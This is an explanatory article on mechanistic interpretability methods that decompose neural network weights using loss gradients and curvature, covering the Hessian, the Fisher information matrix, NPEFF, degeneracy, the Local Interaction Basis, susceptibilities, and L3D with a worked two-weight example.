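# Decomposing neural network weights with loss gradients and loss curvature

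## What can the gradient and curvature of the loss say about a network's weights?

Parameter decomposition is a group of methods for splitting the weights of a trained neural network into parts that each do a small share of its work. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer the computations that networks learn. In some of these methods, researchers look for the parts by measuring how the network's loss or output changes when the weights move slightly in different directions. The gradient gives the first-order term of this change, and the curvature gives the second-order term. Researchers don't yet know whether the directions found this way are the pieces the network computes with or only correlate with those pieces.

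### Weights, mechanisms and activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Listing the entries of all the weight matrices gives one long vector, θ. A point in parameter space, the space of all such vectors, is a full setting of the weights, and a direction is a way of changing many weights together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small language model with 67 million parameters, whose parameter space therefore has 67 million dimensions.

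Nothing in that vector marks where one part ends and the next begins. The parts researchers hope to find are mechanisms, meaning pieces of the learned computation that the network uses on some inputs and not on others. Bushnaq and colleagues assume little more than this. They take for granted that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, because a network that did would have no separable parts. Weights can go unused in at least two ways. A weight matrix may respond only to activation directions that are absent on the current input, so its product with the activations is zero. Or a ReLU neuron may output zero, so the weights leading out of it have no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist at all in networks larger than toy models.

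Most interpretability work has decomposed activations rather than weights. The most popular technique, sparse dictionary learning, looks for a large set of activation directions, called features, only a few of which are present on any one input. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) argue that this captures the features a network has extracted but reveals little about how the network extracted them. Transcoders come closer to showing how, because they fit a set of simple functions that map one layer's activations to another's. But those functions have a different mathematical form from the layer they imitate. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, this makes it hard to relate the functions to the weights, and therefore hard to edit the weights with predictable results.

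There is also a positive argument for looking at weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reports from recent work that gradient descent encodes whatever a network learns directly in its weights, so they are a natural place to search for its mechanisms. This shows that the mechanisms are somewhere in the weights, but not that anyone can separate them. Weight-based and activation-based approaches can also be combined. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each weight component by the activation features it takes in and puts out, and learns the features and components jointly.

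### Superposition

One reason separation is hard is superposition, in which a network stores more features or mechanisms than it has orthogonal directions, so that they overlap. Chrisman and colleagues train a small standard model to compress five input features into two hidden numbers and then reconstruct all five. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so the five features must overlap. The overlaps seldom cause errors because few features are active at once.

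In that model the features overlap, but each weight serves a single feature, so the mechanisms do not overlap. Chrisman and colleagues think it highly unlikely that real networks work this way, because a network would soon run out of directions in parameter space if its mechanisms had to be perpendicular. They call it circuit superposition when mechanisms share weights or, more generally, lie along directions that are not perpendicular.

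### The gradient and the Hessian

The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, usually averaged over a dataset. Viewed as a function of the weights, it forms the loss landscape. If the weights move by a small step d, the loss changes by approximately

L(θ + d) − L(θ) ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd.

Here g is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss along each weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry for weights i and j is the rate at which the slope along i changes as j changes. The first term is therefore the effect of slope, and the second is the effect of curvature.

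Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights against the gradient. At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction, because otherwise a small step downhill would lower the loss further. The first term of the formula is then zero, so directions differ mainly in their curvature. A step of size s along a unit eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λs². Even a small step can therefore raise the loss substantially when λ is large, while the loss stays nearly flat when λ is close to zero.

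Engineers used this formula to prune networks long before anyone used it to study mechanisms. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla used it to choose which weights to delete from a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They estimated the increase in error from deleting a weight u as ½hu², where h is the Hessian's diagonal entry for that weight. The estimates agreed well with the true error until about 800 of some 2,600 weights had been deleted. After that, the neglected terms, which couple pairs of weights or are above second order, became too large. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, then found strong coupling terms in every problem they studied, and showed that ignoring them often led to deleting the wrong weight. This is a reason to study directions that combine many weights rather than single weights.

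One difficulty with the formula is the size of the Hessian. Le Cun and colleagues called theirs enormous at 6.5 million entries, and for a model with 67 million weights it has about 4.5 quadrillion, so anyone using curvature in a modern network has to approximate it. The second difficulty is that the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix such as H are perpendicular to each other, and there are no more of them than there are weights. If a network's mechanisms are in superposition in parameter space, they can't all line up one-to-one with the eigenvectors.

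Real networks are also rarely at an exact minimum of the training loss. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by replacing the training loss with a "behavioral loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and the original. This loss is zero at the original weights and can never be negative, so those weights are an exact minimum wherever training stopped. It also distinguishes between settings of the weights that have the same average training error but compute different functions.

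### The Fisher information matrix

Most work on curvature in large networks uses a stand-in for the Hessian, the Fisher information matrix. To compute it, one takes an input, draws a label at random from the network's own predicted probabilities, and finds the gradient of the log-probability of that label. Multiplying this gradient by its own transpose gives a matrix, and the average of such matrices over labels and inputs is the Fisher:

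F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ].

For any direction v, vᵀFv is an average of squared slopes, so it cannot be negative. The Hessian, however, can have negative curvature away from a minimum.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain when the Fisher and the Hessian agree. With a squared-error loss, the Hessian is the sum of two terms. The first, the Gauss-Newton matrix, sums products of the gradients of the network's outputs. The second multiplies the outputs' second derivatives by the remaining errors, so it vanishes when the network fits the data perfectly. The Fisher equals the Gauss-Newton term, and a generalized version of this result holds for the cross-entropy loss of classifiers and language models. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries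 in Neural Networks*, describe the Fisher as the exact Hessian of a loss whose targets are the network's own outputs. The Fisher is therefore closely related to the behavioral loss. A language model never predicts its text perfectly, so its Fisher only approximates the Hessian of the training loss. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) gives as conditions for this approximation that the network is at a local minimum and is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies.

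Many implementations use the label from the training data instead of drawing it at random. The resulting matrix is called the empirical Fisher, and Kunstner and colleagues show that it does not in general capture curvature. In the extreme case, when a network fits its data perfectly under squared error, the gradient on every training example is zero, so the empirical Fisher is also zero, however sharply the loss curves.

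### An example with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show what an average curvature reveals and what it hides. Let the input be a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and the output

f(x) = (w₁x₁, w₂x₂),

with the loss ½|f − y|² on each example. The model fits its data perfectly, say with w₁ = w₂ = 1. On half of the inputs x₁ is 1, on one input in a hundred x₂ is 1, the two are never 1 together, and otherwise both are 0. The model has two mechanisms, and each is a single weight.

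If the weights move by d = (d₁, d₂), the loss on one example becomes ½(d₁²x₁² + d₂²x₂²). Its gradient at d = 0 is zero on every example. Its Hessian is the diagonal matrix with entries x₁² and x₂².

| Input | Share of inputs | Curvature along w₁ | Curvature along w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 1% | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 100% | 0.5 | 0.01 |

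The first three rows give the per-example curvature, and the last gives the population curvature, so the population Hessian is diag(0.5, 0.01). The Fisher is the same matrix if the outputs are treated as the means of a normal distribution with variance 1. The population loss is fifty times flatter in w₂ than in w₁. Changing w₂ by 0.2 raises the average loss by ½ × 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0002, while the same change in w₁ raises it by 0.01. Yet on an input where x₂ = 1, the change in w₂ raises the loss by 0.02, as much as the change in w₁ does on an input where x₁ = 1. Setting w₂ to zero would add only 0.005 to the average loss but would destroy the model's output on the inputs that depend on w₂.

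So a direction can be flat across a population because the network rarely uses it. A third weight whose input was always 0 would be unused and have a curvature of 0 on every example. A weight whose input is always 0.1 also has a population curvature of 0.01, although the network uses it weakly on every example. Only the per-example curvatures show whether the network uses a weight strongly on a few examples or weakly on all of them.

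Gradients can also carry per-example information if the loss compares an output with something other than the correct answer. For example, an input with x₂ = 1 has output (0, 1), and an input with x₁ = 1 has output (1, 0). If the loss is half the squared distance from the first output to the second, with the second held as a fixed target, its gradient is (0, 1), which is nonzero only for w₂. If the two inputs are swapped, the gradient is (1, 0).

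### Flat directions in trained networks

The loss of a trained network is flat or nearly flat in very many directions. Its Hessian typically has a few large eigenvalues and many near zero, and Kühn and Rosenow attribute most of the near-zero eigenvalues to redundancy in how weights represent a function. In a network of two linear layers, one can multiply the first weight matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse without changing the network's output, so the loss has zero curvature in the corresponding directions. Adding ReLUs breaks most of these symmetries, but only weakly, so the directions stay almost flat.

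To test this on real data, they trained a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They first rescaled the inputs so that 100 input directions dominated. They then counted directions in a linear copy of the network and found 383,232 that leave the output unchanged for every possible input. Another 26,748 change the output only in response to input patterns that hardly vary in the data, so they correspond to w₂, or to the weakly used weight. The remaining 900 have substantial curvature. The ReLU network closely matched the prediction from the linear copy. Apart from nine outliers, its 900 most curved directions lay almost entirely outside the copy's flat ones. The boundary between curved and flat directions was less sharp with the original, unscaled inputs. For a small network of this kind, a flat direction picked at random is far more likely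 to be redundant than to hold a rarely used mechanism.

Moving the weights in a direction of zero curvature can still raise the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues noted in a 2024 paper that this can happen because of terms above second order. For example, if the loss is w⁴, its curvature at w = 0 is zero, but any step away from 0 raises it.

A recent proposal about memorization relies on the contrast between per-example and population curvature. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a memorized training example is sharply curved. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue that memorization corresponds to low curvature when the loss is averaged over many examples, because each memorized example is sharp in its own direction, while shared computation produces curvature in the same directions across examples. They write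 that the idiosyncratic directions "largely cancel in the average". For the Fisher, which they use, the curvature in these directions is diluted rather than cancelled, since no example can contribute negative curvature. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the same work, infers from flatness that changing the weights in these directions affects the loss on very few examples. This is true of the w₂ direction but not of the constantly and weakly used weight, so the inference needs evidence beyond the population curvature.

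Researchers have split weights into parts in three main ways. Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), by Chrisman and colleagues, learns a dictionary of directions in parameter space and approximates each example's gradient with only a few of them. Merullo and colleagues use the eigenvectors of the population curvature, which they estimate with K-FAC, an approximation that Martens and Grosse introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015). Mask-based parameter decomposition, which includes the 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues, learns parts that add up to the original weights and, for each input, masks out the parts that aren't needed to produce the output.

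## Which other methods read a network's structure from its loss landscape?

Before and alongside L3D, researchers tried other ways to infer a network's structure from its loss landscape. NPEFF (2023) splits the Fisher matrices of individual examples into directions in parameter space. The Local Interaction Basis (2024) is based on a theory about redundant weights and splits each layer's activations. Susceptibilities (2025) start from the network's existing parts and measure how each one responds when the data change.

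### Factoring the Fisher matrix of each example

Matena and Raffel (2023) avoid the ambiguity of an average curvature by computing a Fisher matrix for each example and looking for directions that many of these matrices share. They describe this method, NPEFF, in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*.

Earlier researchers clustered examples by their loss gradients. This puts each example in exactly one group, which suits predictions that come from a single mechanism, but Matena and Raffel expect most predictions to have several causes, for example when a passage could continue in more than one way. A loss gradient also reflects the probability of only one answer, while the Fisher matrix covers all the answers the model might give.

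Let F(x) be the Fisher matrix for a single example x. If the weights move by a small step δ, the predicted distribution changes by about ½δᵀF(x)δ, measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. NPEFF approximates the matrix of each example i as

F(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, with every Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

The components hⱼ are directions in parameter space shared by all examples, and Wᵢⱼ measures how much example i depends on component j. In the two-weight model above, two components, one along each weight, reproduce all the per-example matrices exactly, so the rarely used w₂ gets its own component. Unlike eigenvectors, the components don't have to be perpendicular.

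For a model with billions of weights, one such matrix would have quintillions of entries. Matena and Raffel avoid writing it out by using the fact that F(x) = GᵀG, where G has one row per possible answer. Each row is the gradient of that answer's log-probability times the square root of its probability. A random projection compresses each row to 8,192 or 16,192 numbers while roughly preserving the inner products between rows. They then scale all the matrices to the same magnitude so that a few unusual examples with large matrices don't dominate. The fitting alternates between multiplying the coefficients W by positive factors, which keeps them from turning negative, and updating the components h by gradient descent on the squared reconstruction error.

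Matena and Raffel must expand each compressed component h to get a change to the weights. Many parameter vectors compress to the same h, but if the right one consists mostly of zeros, a technique called compressed sensing can find it by searching for a vector whose projection matches h and whose entries have a small total absolute value. They expect such sparse vectors because many weights in a large network have consistently negligible gradients. Before this search, they subtract from h its overlap with the other components, except those that point in nearly the same direction. Since h and −h give the same matrix, they try moving the weights both ways and report the larger effect.

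NPEFF dates from 2023, but the published results come from a later revision that mainly studies SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters. The revision covers four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting questions by topic, identifying what a user wants, and answering trivia. Human raters looked at the examples with the largest coefficients for a component and judged whether they had a common theme. They found one for 78% of the topic components and 90% of the trivia components, compared with 3% and 1% for random groups of examples. One topic component responded to questions about losing weight quickly, and one trivia component to questions about the year in which someone died.

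When Matena and Raffel moved the weights along a component, predictions on its top examples changed far more than predictions on random ones. The ratio was about 45 for trivia and between 12 and 22 for the other tasks. Directions from gradient clustering gave ratios between 4 and 33. Part of this result follows from how the top examples are chosen. Their Fisher matrices contain a large share of hhᵀ, so the formula ½δᵀFδ already implies that a step along h will affect them most. The test confirms that researchers can undo the compression and that the second-order formula still has some predictive value for a step of realistic size, but it doesn't show which computation the step disrupted.

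The correct labels give more independent evidence because NPEFF does not use them. For 20.5% of NPEFF's components in the user-intent task, the top examples all shared a correct label but the model's predictions differed. Such a component carries information about the right answer even when other influences override it. The figure was 6.3% for sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding activation features, and zero for gradient clustering. On question topics, NPEFF's lead over sparse autoencoders was small (1.9% against 1.0%).

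Matena and Raffel also used the components to study why examples in a prompt help. SmolLM2 classified 63.8% of the film reviews correctly without examples and 91.6% with six well-chosen ones. They gave each component the correct label shared by most of its top reviews, then classified each review by a vote of the components, weighted by their coefficients on that review. This classifier was right 88.7% of the time, although it used only the model's behavior without examples in the prompt. Much of the needed information was therefore already in the model. Gradient clusters reached 84.8% in the same way, so this finding depends little on NPEFF's finer decomposition.

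The method does not determine how many components a network has, so the researcher has to choose the number. On the sentiment task, raising it from 32 to 2,048 steadily lowered the reconstruction error on new examples from 0.54 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 means nothing is reconstructed. As the number grew, general components tended to split into more specific ones.

### Degeneracy and singular learning theory

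Unlike NPEFF, which looks for directions that change the output, the 2024 paper on degeneracy by Bushnaq and colleagues starts from directions that leave the output unchanged. A network is degenerate when many settings of its weights compute the same function, as with the two linear layers described earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that degeneracy obscures the network's structure, and that a description without it would be easier to interpret.

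Their measure of degeneracy comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which different parameters can give the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of parameter space where the loss is within ε of its minimum. The learning coefficient λ describes how fast this volume shrinks as ε does:

λ = lim ε · d log V(ε)/dε, as ε → 0.

If the loss rises quadratically along k weights and is flat along all the others, V is proportional to ε^(k/2) and 2λ = k. Here 2λ is the number of weights that matter, and it equals the rank of the Hessian. The two can differ because the learning coefficient λ also reflects changes in the loss that don't appear in its curvature. For the loss w⁴, the low-loss region is an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so 2λ is 1/2, while the rank of the Hessian at the origin is 0. For the loss w₁²w₂², the Hessian at the origin also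 has rank 0, but 2λ is 1, because moving either weight alone from the origin leaves the loss unchanged while moving both raises it.

Singular learning theory implies that learning favors solutions with a low λ, and that such solutions generalize better. This result concerns Bayesian learning with unlimited data, at the global minimum of the loss. To adapt it to real networks, Bushnaq and colleagues replace the training loss with the behavioral loss introduced above and stop at a finite ε, so that settings count as equivalent if they differ only by noise. They define the effective parameter count as twice the learning coefficient of this loss at scale ε. The count depends on the scale. For the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a very small c, the quartic term dominates when w moves much further than c, and w counts as half a parameter. On a finer scale, it counts as a whole one. The paper leaves open how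 to choose ε.

To find where degeneracy comes from, the authors write the gradient of an output with respect to a single weight as a product of two numbers. One is the activation that the weight multiplies, and the other is the derivative of the output with respect to the input of the neuron it feeds. This leads them to three sources:

- The activations in a layer may be linearly dependent. If one activation always equals the sum of two others, a neuron in the next layer can put less weight on it and correspondingly more on the other two, and its input stays the same. Every neuron in the next layer can do this separately, so a dependence in a layer that feeds 100 neurons frees 100 directions.
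- The derivatives passed back to a layer may be linearly dependent. Each dependence again gives a set of directions with zero curvature, though not always completely flat ones.
- Several ReLU neurons may be on and off for exactly the same inputs. On those inputs they act as a linear layer, so one can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in the next layer. A group of s such neurons gives up to s² free directions. Attention heads with identical attention patterns allow something similar.

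Bushnaq and colleagues present these as a starting point and not as a complete list.

They then connect degeneracy to modularity, and so to the hope that networks have separable mechanisms. Suppose a network consists of two modules with separate inputs and outputs. A free direction in one module stays free however the other module's weights move, so the network has as many free directions as the two modules have in total. If the modules interact, moving along one free direction can close off another, as with w₁²w₂². Other things being equal, modular networks are more degenerate, so learning should favor them. They estimate that an interaction removes free directions roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its strength, and that one weaker than √ε removes none. They propose searching for modules by dividing the network to minimize the sum of the logarithms of the interaction strengths between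 modules.

The argument is heuristic, and the paper points out its gaps. It counts free directions only while the weights that could link the modules stay fixed. It also doesn't establish whether most low-loss networks are modular, since non-modular solutions may be far more common.

### The Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, tests the theory by describing each layer's activations in new coordinates that remove the first two kinds of degeneracy. The method splits activations rather than weights, but its reasoning starts from the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. If activations and backpropagated derivatives vary independently, one layer's Hessian is approximately a product of two smaller matrices, one for the activations and one for the derivatives. K-FAC uses the same approximation. A direction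 that is flat in either matrix is then flat in the layer's Hessian.

The change of basis, which the authors call LIB, has these steps:

1. Subtract the mean from the layer's activations f over a dataset. Call this operation H.
2. Find the principal components of the activations, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Rotate to these with a matrix U, drop directions with almost no variance, and rescale the rest by D^(−1/2) so that each has a variance of 1.
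3. Starting from the last layer and working backwards, compute for each input the Jacobian J, which lists how each new coordinate of the next layer responds to each rescaled coordinate of this one.
4. Average JᵀJ over the dataset and find its eigenvectors V and eigenvalues Λ. Rotate to the eigenvectors, drop those with almost no effect on the next layer, and scale the others by the square roots of their eigenvalues.

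The new coordinates are

f̂ = Λ^(1/2) V D^(−1/2) U H f.

The second rotation does not reintroduce correlations, because after step 2 the activations vary equally in all directions. It should also leave each coordinate interacting with only a few coordinates in the next layer. There is a proof of this for purely linear networks, but for others it is a guess. Both rotations use averages over the dataset, so they have the same ambiguity as population curvature.

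To compare LIB with the principal components from step 2, the team drew a graph of the interactions between adjacent layers and removed the weakest interactions until performance fell. Their first test used five small transformers that add two numbers modulo 113. In the middle layer, 14 principal components had no visible effect on later layers, compared with 3 LIB directions. Keeping 99.9% accuracy required fewer interactions with LIB than with principal components in all five models across the attention layer, but in only three across the following layer. LIB's directions were not consistently easier to interpret, and its modules only sometimes separated the frequencies that the models use for addition.

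LIB did better on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and reached an accuracy of about 47%. LIB gave sparser interactions than principal components in every layer of all five networks, and 25 interactions between each pair of layers preserved almost all the accuracy. In each layer, LIB also isolated one direction that distinguishes animals from vehicles, while the principal components spread this distinction over several directions. When the researchers corrected the value of that one direction using the true category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports their interpretation of the direction.

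LIB did not improve meaningfully on principal components in language models. In GPT2-small, its first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but principal component analysis found these too. Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain which inputs activated it moderately. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove between 80% and 95% of the interactions in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, and LIB's advantage was slight and noisy. The advantage was more consistent in TinyStories-1M, a model with one million parameters, but they judged that even a gain of that size would not make GPT2-small easier to understand. They found no modules in either model.

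The authors suspect that the negative result comes from LIB's assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Under superposition, a layer has more features than dimensions, so no rotation could give each feature its own direction. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because LIB also relies on averages and assumes that linear dependences are the main source of degeneracy. The result dates from 2024 and comes from small models, but it explains why later methods allow more parts than dimensions.

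### Susceptibilities

Singular learning theory also led to a method that uses parts the architecture already provides instead of setting a new basis. These are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how each head responds to a small change in the data, then decompose the resulting table of responses.

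Suppose the data distribution q shifts slightly towards another distribution q′, such as computer code, so that it becomes (1 − h)q + hq′. The loss landscape changes a little, and so do the weight settings that fit the data well. To describe these settings, Baker and colleagues use a probability distribution over weights near the trained point w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²).

Settings with a low loss are more likely, and the second term keeps the weights close to w*. For a component C, the researchers track φ_C, the increase in loss when only the weights of C move. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes with h, divided by nβ. They show that it equals

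χ = −Cov(φ_C, L′ − L),

where L′ is the loss on the shifted data. They can therefore estimate the response without retraining the network. They sample many nearby weight settings by taking noisy gradient steps around w*, a procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, and compute the covariance over the samples.

The same formula works for a single token (a word or piece of a word) if the token's loss replaces L′. After the researchers subtract each head's average, a negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less likely. They read this as a sign that the head helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses it. If the overall loss were exactly quadratic and the samples spread symmetrically around w*, only the curvature of the token's loss would contribute to the covariance, not its gradient.

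The main experiment used a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads in two layers. Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and found the principal components of the resulting table. The largest component was nearly the same for all heads and separated the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated all the heads that an earlier study had assigned to the induction circuit from all the others. This circuit continues a repeated sequence by copying what came after its first occurrence. The separation held in four independently trained models. A third component partly matched heads known to predict closing brackets.

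Susceptibilities recovered a known circuit without using prior information about it, which is good evidence that the responses they measure reflect real structure. On individual tokens, however, they had almost no correlation with the change in loss after a head was removed. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities and head removal provide different information. It also means that a head's large susceptibility doesn't show that a prediction would fail without that head.

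Later work extended the method. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four training runs produced models with a very similar overall organization, even though the models used different heads for tasks such as induction. That study relied on UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data as a picture and can distort distances. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) replaced visual inspection with a clustering algorithm. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M (14 million parameters) and found 510 clusters with a recognizable theme, such as exponents in formulas or the first word of a sentence. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in the larger Pythia-70M. The clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

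These clusters group tokens, though, not weights. Gordon and colleagues explain them by writing each token's susceptibility as a sum over patterns in the data. Each term is the product of two factors. The first is how strongly the pattern accounts for the token, which depends only on the data. The second is how strongly the model responds to the pattern. A cluster therefore suggests that the model has learned a pattern, but doesn't show which weights compute it. *Patterning* (2026) adds a causal test. Giving more or less weight to training data along the second principal component sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit, so the component tracks something that forms during training.

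### From flat directions to parts of the weights

Of these methods, only NPEFF produces directions in parameter space. But its components add up to Fisher matrices rather than to the weights, so they can't be run as smaller networks or checked against the whole network. All of these methods also require a lot of computation. Per-example Fisher matrices take more time and storage than gradients, and computing the Jacobians for LIB took about 24 GPU-hours on GPT2-small even with a random approximation. Susceptibilities need a separate round of sampling for every head, and Baker and colleagues note that the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood.

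The idea of degeneracy did carry over to the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the first mask-based method, APD, cites it as a direct inspiration. The learning coefficient measures degeneracy over the whole dataset, while APD looks for directions that can be removed on some inputs but not on others. Chrisman and colleagues, who also cite the degeneracy paper, look for the same kind of selectivity in the gradients of individual examples.

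## How does L3D learn subnetworks from gradients?

L3D uses one gradient per example, whereas NPEFF needs a whole Fisher matrix. L3D learns a dictionary of directions, which Chrisman and colleagues call subnetworks. It must approximate each gradient with only a few subnetworks, so if the network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, each subnetwork should correspond to one mechanism.

### The gradient relative to a reference output

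Let W be the vector of weights to decompose, W₀ its trained value, and f(x, W) the network's output on an input x. L3D compares this output with a reference output y and takes the gradient

∇D = ∇_W D(f(x, W), y), evaluated at W = W₀.

D is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two outputs are. Chrisman and colleagues use a normalized squared error for networks that output plain numbers and KL divergence for networks that output probabilities. The reference output stays fixed while the weights vary, so a small step along the gradient moves the network's output away from the reference, and a small step against it moves the output closer. The method needs the trained network and some inputs, but no correct answers.

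An example's own output can't be its reference. By the chain rule, the gradient is

∇D = Jᵀe,

where J lists how each output responds to each weight and e is the gradient of D with respect to the outputs. If D is half the squared distance, e is f(x, W₀) − y. When y is the example's own output, e is zero, and so is the whole gradient. KL divergence behaves the same way, because it also has its minimum where the two outputs are equal. Only the curvature would then carry information about the weights, and for KL divergence that curvature is the per-example Fisher matrix that NPEFF factors.

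Chrisman and colleagues considered three other references. A uniform output, with the same value in every entry, ignores the data, so it favors subnetworks that affect unusually high or low output values. The mean output comes from the data, but averaging can erase correlations between outputs. For instance, if a classifier always confidently answers either "cat" or "dog", its mean output is unlike any answer it gives. They chose the output of another randomly selected example, which keeps those correlations but could slow learning because it varies so much. They did not test this choice rigorously, but all three references gave reasonable results on toy models in early prototypes, and random references caused no convergence problems.

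Someone looking for a specific mechanism could choose the pairs by hand instead. Chrisman and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, pairing examples that differ only in the behavior of interest or comparing two models' outputs on the same example.

The reference also affects which mechanisms L3D can detect. Suppose the weight from the earlier example whose input is always 0.1 has a value of 1 and its own output. That output is 0.1 on every example, so it never differs from a random reference, and the gradient for this weight is always zero. L3D would miss this weight, even though it has the same population curvature as the rarely used w₂. Chrisman and colleagues leave open whether a decomposition should include a circuit that is relevant to every output, as a kind of scaffolding for more specific circuits. L3D can still detect a mechanism that the network uses on every input if the mechanism's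 effect on the output varies.

### Learning the dictionary

L3D learns two matrices. The encoder V_in has one row per subnetwork and turns a gradient into a list of coefficients, one for each subnetwork. The decoder V_out has one column per subnetwork and turns the coefficients back into a gradient. Between the two steps, L3D sets all but the largest coefficients to zero:

∇D ≈ V_out Λ V_in ∇D.

Λ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coefficient L3D keeps and a 0 for each one it drops. The columns of V_out are the subnetworks.

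The training loop has these steps:

1. Draw a batch of inputs and a random reference example for each.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence for each pair at the trained weights. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient over a batch, but L3D needs a separate one for each example.
3. Multiply each gradient by V_in to get its coefficients.
4. Rank all the coefficients in the batch by absolute value, keep the top fraction k, and set the rest to zero.
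5. Multiply the remaining coefficients by V_out to reconstruct the gradients.
6. Compute the reconstruction loss, L = ‖∇D − V_out Λ V_in ∇D‖ / ‖∇D‖. A loss of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing zero gives a loss of 1.
7. Update V_in and V_out to lower L, then rescale every column of V_out to length 1.

The network's own weights never change during this process.

Without the rescaling in step 7, doubling a row of V_in and halving the matching column of V_out would double the subnetwork's coefficient but leave its contribution unchanged, so L3D would rank it higher in step 4 and select it more often.

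L3D learns the encoder V_in separately, instead of using the transpose of V_out, because subnetworks may overlap. Suppose one subnetwork points along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.6, 0.8) lies entirely along the second, but its inner product with the first is still 0.6. A learned encoder can correct for this by using (1, −0.75) as its row for the first subnetwork, which gives a coefficient of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. When there are more subnetworks than dimensions, no encoder can remove all the overlaps, and L3D relies on the selection step to discard small unwanted coefficients.

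Step 4 comes from work on activations. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) argued that keeping the same number of features for every sample is too restrictive. When features were ranked across a whole batch instead, some samples used a single feature and others more than 80. L3D can likewise assign more subnetworks to a complicated example than to a simple one. But it tends to assign more subnetworks to examples with large gradients too, because their coefficients are larger.

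Two other methods avoid this imbalance by rescaling. NPEFF scales all its Fisher matrices to the same magnitude. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) learned a sparse dictionary from a fine-tuned language model's training gradients. To keep high-curvature directions from dominating the dictionary, Rosser first divided each gradient's component along each direction by the square root of that direction's estimated curvature, then scaled every gradient to length 1. L3D's algorithm has no such correction, so a sensitive direction can take up more of the dictionary than a less sensitive one that matters equally to the network's behavior.

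Chrisman and colleagues used nearly the same settings throughout. For toy models, they trained on 1,000 examples in batches of 32 for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). They used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01, which they multiplied by 0.8 every 100 steps. For a small language model and an image classifier, they used 10,000 examples, 100 epochs, and a learning rate of 0.005, which they multiplied by 0.8 every 10 epochs.

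They always set k to 0.1. With 100 subnetworks, this keeps an average of ten per example, but with five it keeps an average of only 0.5. They acknowledge that k should probably have been at least 0.2 for one of their five-subnetwork models.

### The two-weight model

The earlier model with output (w₁x₁, w₂x₂) and both weights equal to 1 shows how the selection step separates mechanisms. When D is half the squared distance, each entry of the gradient is an output minus its reference, multiplied by the matching input. This is why the input (1, 0) with the reference (0, 1) gave the gradient (1, 0), and swapping the input and reference gave (0, 1).

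With the input frequencies from before, random pairing gives these gradients:

| Input | Reference | Gradient | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | any other output | (1, 0) | 25% |
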